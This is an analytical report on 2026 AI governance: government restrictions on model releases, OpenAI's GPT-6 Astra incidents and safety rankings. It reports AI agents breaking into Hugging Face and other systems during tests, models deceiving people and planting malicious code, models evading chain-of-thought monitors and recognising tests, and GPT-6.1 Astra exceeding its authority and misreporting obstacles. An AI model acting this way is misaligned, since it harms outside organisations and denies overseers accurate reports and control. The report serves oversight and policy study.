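Even if the government was right to worry, its restriction was poorly suited to the danger. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, but a jailbreak works the same way for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported problem concerned Fable's safeguards and Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners. As worded, it even barred the British testers who had helped Anthropic attack those safeguards before launch.

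Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. This repair was odd as well, because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses them, a user can still get much the same answer. To explain why the restrictions were lifted, Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), but this does not identify a risk that had fallen.

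Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. A scale like this would have given the two sides something specific to argue about, though the companies drafting it make some of the products it would be used to judge.

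### How the GPT-5.6 preview worked

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). According to Axios, this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release.

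OpenAI partly agreed about the capability. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reported that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but it placed Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

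About 20 companies got access on 26 June. It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing them. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI merely sent a list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participants, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI did not name the companies, and its announcement gives no criteria for choosing them.

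The preview covered all three versions, including Terra, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, a model that was already public. But OpenAI reported that all three got much better at hacking when they had more time to reason, so the government had some grounds for including the weaker ones.

OpenAI accepted the limit as a short-term step and the quickest way to a general release. It rejected government approval as a long-term arrangement, arguing that the approval process kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners.

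| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it acted | A binding order | A request |
| Who could use the model | Nobody at first, then some American organisations with Mythos 5 | About 20 companies |
| What the developer disputed | The facts and the process | The process, if it became permanent |

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but refusing would have been a considerable risk, because the government had forced its main rival to take two models offline less than two weeks before OpenAI agreed.

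### What a forced restriction says about the developer

Anthropic's compliance with the order of 12 June is not evidence of care, because a careless company would also have obeyed. Nor is the order evidence of carelessness, since the government never showed that Anthropic had missed a serious danger. An outsider learns more from what each developer did before the government intervened.

Anthropic says that American officials, Britain's AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and that it doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 processor-hours on automated attacks on its own safeguards. These figures are self-reported, and effort is only an indirect measure of success, but they are more direct evidence of the developers' care than the restrictions on access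 are.

A government request can also make a developer's motives harder to judge. In the same announcement, OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government and described a "phased release" as its response to uncertainty about the model's risks. Both explanations may be true, but if OpenAI would have made the model generally available on 26 June without the request, it deserves little credit for the caution. OpenAI could have answered this question by publishing the release plan it had before the request.

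### Why a secret threshold is hard to trust

There are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret. A developer could train its model to do well or badly on a published test, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses American agencies know about. But outsiders need to know the threshold to tell whether the government treats companies alike.

Suppose the NSA restricts one company's model but allows a rival's. The rival's model may have scored lower, or the rival may have had more political influence. Publishing the threshold and the scores would let anyone tell whether the decision was fair or corrupt.

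The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres depend on the government for money, not on AI developers, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

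The government could also borrow the method Anthropic used for unrepaired flaws. It could now publish a hash of the document that sets the threshold, then publish the document itself in a year or two. The threshold would stay secret until then, and officials could not quietly change it to suit a favoured company.

### Should a public authority decide?

Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. A government has intelligence that no company has, such as which hostile groups are short of skilled hackers, and it does not normally lose sales when it delays a product. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

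The events of June 2026 were a weak demonstration of these advantages. Congress had not passed such a law. Private experts could evaluate the Amazon finding that was central to the dispute, and officials never said that classified knowledge had made a difference. The government may also gain an interest in sales, since RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have favoured taking government stakes in AI companies.

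The suspicion of favouritism has a basis. Anthropic was suing the government after the Pentagon had labelled it a security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI and Trump had told agencies to stop using Claude. The government gave Anthropic an order and later sent OpenAI a request. But it did restrict OpenAI, and a request made more sense for a model that nobody was using yet. The record is consistent with bias, but also with improvisation by officials. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules.

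Delay hurts defenders as well as ordinary customers, because under the executive order even trusted partners wait while the government reviews a model. If an equally capable open-weight model is four months away, a full 30-day review uses up a quarter of the defenders' head start. The loss is smaller if the agencies use the month to find and repair flaws themselves, and the order creates a clearing house to coordinate such repairs.

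Allies had the most reason to complain, because foreign users of Fable 5 lost access overnight and waited 19 days to get it back. Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, which The Decoder reported was still limited to approved American organisations when it returned. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If so, the controls would move some users to open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

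A public authority could still do this job better than a developer. RUSI points to the European Union, where a published law defines the AI Office's powers over models and companies can contest decisions made under it. The American arrangement of June gave the government a similar power over access without those protections, so it lacked much of the legitimacy that is the best argument for letting a government decide.

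### What became of the framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, and it briefed companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the text, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies had not seen the details before the briefing.

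*Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the text, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, does not clearly define "state of the art", and leaves out open models. Both the state-of-the-art requirement and the exclusion of open models are questionable. A model just behind the most capable one can still be dangerous, yet the requirement could exclude it. Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can recall their weights once they are published. A voluntary American review might have little influence on Chinese developers, but it could cover American ones, such as OpenAI if it publishes a successor to gpt-oss.

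Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally opposes heavy regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers that were not briefed cannot easily judge whether to volunteer.

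The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the White House turned to an accord in which companies promised to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order.

GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are closed models with the hacking skills that the framework was meant to cover. Anthropic had promised in June to give the government early access to such models, so the government probably reviewed Mythos 5.2. But participation is voluntary and the June order does not require public notice of it, so the promise and the release dates do not establish that either model went through the framework. Each developer could show that its model did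 by publishing when the government had access and whether the NSA designated the model as covered.

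## GPT-6 Astra and the models kept inside: when withholding is not enough

Access programmes and government orders control who outside a company can use a model, but not what the model does while the company runs it on its own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they attacked Hugging Face. A month later the company suspected that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest danger level in its safety framework, which requires protections during development as well as at release.

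| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test |
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for hacking |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI began releasing Astra |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra |
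| 24 November | Axios reported a dispute over keeping the strongest models for internal use |

### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, on agents, which are copies of a model that carry out long jobs with software tools. Hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part and that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role. OpenAI learned of the attack a week later and has since deactivated the unnamed model.

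GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but OpenAI was testing a version that ordinary customers could not use. The company had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI later tested those safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch them off. Its framework requires it to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could get out of it. A thorough test runs the model when it is most capable and least restrained, so safety depends on isolating and monitoring the computers it runs on.

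Britain's AISI had similar trouble that month. It told agents to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve hidden text. It gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it disabled the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, AISI noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff began to investigate within minutes. They identified 19 events. OpenAI reports that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another laboratory's models. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had never before seen a model deceive a real person so severely without being prompted to.

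Anthropic had disclosed its own incidents a few days earlier. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Claude models, including an internal one, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's later reviews found more cases. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists break-ins at a German coding forum, Australia's Medicare system and a service that distributes Ruby software. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases of its agents posting images that ChatGPT users had supplied to photo-sharing websites. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that many of the publicly known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI had never planned to release.

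The incidents advertised the models' skill, and some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. But a government institute reported one of the incidents, which happened during its own test. The incidents also hurt OpenAI, which paused training and had to explain break-ins at other organisations.

### What OpenAI's framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). The thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

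| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does to the risk | Significantly increases an existing danger | Creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent |
| Before release | "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | The same |
| During development | Appropriate security controls | Safeguards as well, "irrespective of deployment plans" |
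| Extra rule for hacking | Protections against the model's own harmful actions in large-scale internal deployment | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

The High rule for internal deployment already applied in July, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats GPT-5.6 Sol as High for hacking. But the framework doesn't make clear whether a test with hundreds of agents counts as "deployment", so a developer could follow the rule for its employees' daily use and still leave its tests poorly protected.

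As of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes many new protections and concludes that they reduce the risk enough to release Astra, but it does not refer readers to a published Critical standard they could use to check that conclusion.

OpenAI also did not stop all development. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It held back a large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards, until 28 August. Under the rule, this work could continue only if OpenAI had settled its Critical standards internally by the time it suspected Astra had reached that level. Otherwise, OpenAI had to halt it. The company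 could show whether it followed the rule by publishing the standards and the date it adopted them.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking capabilities in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

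OpenAI had used precautionary ratings before, at the lower threshold. It treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for hacking in February 2026. OpenAI said in a 2025 system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to apply the safeguards anyway. The card was copied by ConductAtlas, a site that records changes to such documents.

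Under a precautionary rating, a developer adds protections unless tests show that a danger is absent, instead of the usual practice of adding them once tests show that it is present. This is sensible when the possible harm is large and the tests are imperfect. The rating can also carry over to later models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) announced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High hacking ability. Those safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3-Codex.

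The phrase "cannot rule out" is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, because a company that had run no tests could truthfully use it. It is informative only if the developer then investigates. OpenAI did so with Astra and confirmed the rating 25 days later.

The August statement also had greater consequences for OpenAI than the earlier ratings. A High rating mainly means stronger protections at launch, so OpenAI can still release the product. The possible Critical rating disrupted Astra's development, and a spokesperson told Forlini that the pauses and extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks.

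### Was Astra really Critical?

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of the flaws it was asked to exploit during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

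The most relevant evidence came from long laboratory attacks on real software. Human experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to give Astra ideas or steer its research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 assistant agents.

- For the browser, Astra needed 29 hours to build an attack that escaped the browser's protective layer and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.
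- For the operating system, it took no more than 12 hours to find unknown flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and its failure against fully hardened targets is the main reason to doubt the rating.

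OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. The laboratory tests are strong evidence that Astra could work without human guidance, but the reported successes were against only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have read the threshold more strictly and left the model at High. It chose the rating that imposed more duties on it, which counts in its favour, although the rating also helps it advertise Astra to the security customers it is trying to win.

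### What the public version refuses

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to include all paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government, could use the model's full hacking skills.

The public version blocks attacks that combine several exploits and large automated searches for flaws. It completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, and 7.4 per cent of requests for authorised attack exercises. With the permissions of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier, it completed 92 and 77 per cent. The public restrictions therefore stop much legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that its monitors might also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

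Without the outer filters, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters are supposed to catch much of the rest. Four private firms attacked the model and filters together and were told which layer had blocked them, but found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

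Another monitor looks for harmful actions that the user never asked for. It reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a task. But OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor steps in, because it runs while the model is working. For some requests from customers' software, it can send an alert but can't stop the task.

Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra and extended the monitoring to every use of the model with tools, including tests and training. The monitors can page staff, who can stop the work. Before employees can use a new version, it must pass alignment tests, which check whether a model follows its instructions and stays within its limits. These measures address the July failures more directly than any restriction on customers could.

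### Two tests of restraint, two results

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed nearby a vulnerable system that they had no permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into that system in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

AISI's test of a pre-release version was less reassuring. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI's hacking filters were off. In some runs Astra attacked unrelated open-source projects. It invented identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, then tried to get them to accept malicious code. Other AI models simulated the projects and the developers, so nobody was harmed.

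| What Astra's instructions said about the internet | Runs with this behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| More explicitly off limits | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

Clear instructions greatly reduced the rate of these attacks, but even the lower rate matters at the scale developers run tests. At 0.4 per cent, 1,000 runs would produce about four attacks, with a 98 per cent chance of at least one. On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

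The results don't show how often a customer would see this behaviour, because customers' requests pass through the filters. They are more relevant to a developer's own tests, where the filters are often off. Astra also often considered that it might be in a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation would be less worrying. But in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated and then acted outside their limits.

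Astra's good behaviour in tests is hard to interpret because the model often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research, which had three days to look for deception and sabotage, found such mentions in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

### A monitor with less to read

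OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If an agent writes that it will use a stolen password, a monitor can flag it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, disclosed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

Astra also had more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI told models to do things like alternate capital and small letters in their reasoning, or think about something else. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 61 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one example, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning while correctly answering a history question.

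The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors. Astra hardly ever went undetected when a monitor tuned to one sabotage test had access to its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning in unrelated text. But the general monitor that OpenAI uses every day sometimes gave sabotage too low a priority to page the security team.

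OpenAI released Astra anyway because it considered the model better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI employees' work, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The argument is reasonable, but some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from the monitoring that has become less reliable. OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline beyond "a limit", and promised to explain its approach later.

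### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways. It went beyond what users had authorised, for example by using outside tools without asking, and it did not always tell them accurately what it had done.

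The two faults are worse together. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might copy the company's code to an outside service for testing. If it reports this, the user can delete the copy and change the passwords. Otherwise, the user won't know that anything needs fixing.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. Asianet Newsable reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had overcome earlier "laziness". OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further, rewarding the right behaviour.

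The cancellation is better evidence of care than Anthropic's quiet delay of Claude in 2022. OpenAI had a nearly finished product with a planned launch month, and a named executive gave specific reasons for cancelling it just before the company's developer conference. Commercial motives could still have contributed, since businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work. The accounts by Engadget and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, don't give the model's scores or the level it had to reach, so readers can't tell how badly it failed.

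Jain also told the Journal that OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe, but had an "extremely high bar" for models it shipped to users. This suggests that a model can fail the test for release and still be acceptable for internal work. A lower bar for internal use is defensible if the model is confined to an isolated computer, but harder to defend if it can reach employees' files, passwords or the internet.

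### Did GPT-6.2 Astra meet the standard?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better professional work at prices 20 per cent lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives the safety case in more detail, and thezvi quotes and criticises its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| What OpenAI examined | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
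|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of work by agents | Similar |
| Reporting known obstacles in its work | More likely to leave them out |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Signs that it knows it is being tested | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at it in some tests |

The similar scores suggest that OpenAI had largely repaired GPT-6.1's tendency to exceed its authority. The evidence about honesty is weaker. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, and the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about. OpenAI did disclose this among the system card's main findings, and the card has a section on "blocker deception", which appears to be the company's name for the fault.

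These findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, the last Astra model that OpenAI had released. To judge whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, a reader needs both models' scores on the same test and the score required for release. For example, if GPT-6.1 misreported its work in 6 per cent of tasks, GPT-6.2 did so in 3 per cent and the limit was 2 per cent, GPT-6.2 would be a clear improvement, but OpenAI still should not have released it.

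Thezvi argues that similar scores may even mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because stronger models recognise tests more often and people give them harder tasks. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some biology tests as tests and did worse on them as a result, whether or not this was a conscious choice. This is his interpretation of uneven results, which could have other explanations.

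On 18 November OpenAI described its new procedures in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems. These procedures address the faults that caused trouble in the summer. However, OpenAI employees carry out the reviews, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board provides the oversight.

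GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Much of the danger arises before any customer has access, because the model could corrupt test results or hide weaknesses in the software OpenAI uses to build and check its next models.

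### Should the strongest models stay inside?

Six days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute at both companies. More than two dozen unnamed people told Axios that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

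| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Internal models are far more powerful than the public ones | Unnamed sources, though both companies have published mathematical results from unreleased models |
| They are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | Unnamed sources, though the summer's incidents show that control has failed |
| The most advanced ones hide their reasoning or invent a harmless version of it | Unnamed sources. OpenAI has published related results for Astra, mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring |
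| Executives may put profit before safety | Unnamed employees |
| New safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases | An OpenAI spokesperson, and the company's post of 18 November |
| Development is becoming too fast to keep safe | Anthropic's alignment lead, in a public post in September |

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and they agree with much of what the companies have published. But worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the number of sources doesn't show how common their view is. Outsiders also can't check these claims about models they have never seen.

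A serious argument for keeping such models inside the company is that it can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than millions of customers, and criminals cannot use a model they have no access to. Some people think outsiders could still benefit through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. The company might run a powerful model itself and release only the medicines or proofs it helps produce.

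"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training, and that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because an unreleased model with no outside users played a key role in it.

### Who can check an internal model?

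When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and competitors start to find its faults. Users discovered Grok 4's surname problem by asking an ordinary question. An internal model gets none of this scrutiny, and its developer has fewer duties to report on it. OpenAI's framework requires testing of important agents even if only employees use them, but the company promises to publish results only for "major deployments". Under California's law, developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to a state office, and the public doesn't see them.

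A company that keeps its best model to itself also gains power over everyone else. It can use the model to find flaws in other people's software, or to speed up its own research and widen its lead. Outsiders might not know the model exists until something goes wrong. OpenAI has begun to publish reports on its models' misbehaviour, and its *Safety Systems* page lists the first six cases. But Altman admitted in September that the company had not disclosed incidents as quickly as it would have liked.

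OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Pachocki's earlier essay, *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Unlike rules about release, limits on development would cover internal models.

The limits would have to apply to every developer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two developers each gain 3 points if both slow down, because the danger falls. If only one slows down, it loses 2 and the other gains 5. If neither does, each gets 0. Each developer does 2 points better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and get 0 when they could each have had 3. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February for weakening its promise to pause, saying that the world could become less safe if one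 developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking a shared limit would make slowing down the better choice for both developers. But the penalty applies only if someone detects the breach, so a 10-point penalty would work only if the chance of detection exceeded 20 per cent. Inspectors who saw only released models would have little chance of detecting a breach, so a shared limit would need independent inspectors with access to the companies' training records and internal systems.

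## Judging developers that say little: safety rankings and their limits

Outsiders know about many of GPT-6 Astra's faults because OpenAI published them. Anyone who judged developers only by the faults they admit would rank the most secretive one first. Safety rankings try to avoid this by also grading what companies disclose. One prominent ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

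### How the Institute makes its index

The Future of Life Institute publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and was still the latest listed on the Institute's website in early December. It covers nine companies, chosen mainly by how their released models ranked on 11 April on Arena, a public leaderboard. The Institute also made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten but kept its place for one more edition.

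The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June. They used company documents, news reports, other researchers' test results and a 35-question survey that they had sent to the companies in April. The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk Assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders checked them.
- Current Harms covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
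- Safety Frameworks covers the companies' written policies.
- Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing covers openness about how models should behave, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

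Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. They include Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Each grader decides how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The Institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or half of them gave an A and half an F.

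Because of the June cut-off, the grades don't cover the attack on Hugging Face or the release that OpenAI cancelled in September. Some of the evidence was already out of date in June. For dangerous abilities, the experts received xAI's card for Grok 4.1, although its more detailed card for Grok 4.20 was dated 7 April.

### The scores, with and without information sharing

Press accounts disagree about the ranking. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.AI eighth, but the Institute's table puts Z.AI fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The Institute's report also contradicts itself once, giving OpenAI a C+ in the text and a C in the table. The C is correct, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3 on the Institute's scale.

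| Company | Overall score and grade | Score without Information Sharing | Current Harms grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.45 to 2.53 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.14 to 2.20 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 1.81 to 1.87 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.24 to 1.32 | D- | Yes |
| Z.AI | 0.88 (D-) | 0.80 to 0.86 | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.78 to 0.84 | C- | No |
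| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 0.52 to 0.58 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 0.36 to 0.42 | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | 0.20 to 0.26 | F | No |

The third column is calculated from the published figures. The Institute gives only a letter grade for each domain and seems to round down, so a D- can mean any score from 0.7 to just under 1.0. To leave out Information Sharing for Mistral, we multiply its overall score of 0.33 by six to get 1.98, subtract the score for its D- in that domain, and divide the rest by five.

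Without the domain that openly grades disclosure, the ranking order stays the same, except that Z.AI and Alibaba are too close to separate. But disclosure also affects scores in the other domains, because the experts can give little credit for a dangerous-capability test they have never heard of.

The Current Harms domain depends least on what companies choose to publish, since outside researchers designed its benchmarks and journalists and courts uncovered many of the incidents. Z.AI and Alibaba, which publish little about their safety work, do better in this domain than Meta, even though Meta ranks fourth overall. The experts marked Meta down over children's safety, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million. xAI, which has published a safety framework, unlike Z.AI and Alibaba, failed the domain after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of children.

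### When missing evidence counts as zero

The scores for whistleblowing policies show most clearly how a developer's silence affects its rating. The Future of Life Institute checked each policy for 29 features, such as anonymous reporting, and gave up to 10 points per feature. It gave 0 for any feature it had no information about.

| Company | Average out of 10 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Public policy |
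| Google | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Public policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Survey answers and a public harassment policy |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | Public code of ethics |
| Mistral | 0.5 | A short public statement |
| Z.AI | 0.0 | None, because it skipped this part of the survey |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | None |

Google has no public whistleblowing policy, so it earned most of its 5.6 points by describing its rules to the Institute. Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it did not answer the survey and received almost no points. Its employees may be as well protected as Google's, or they may have almost no protection.

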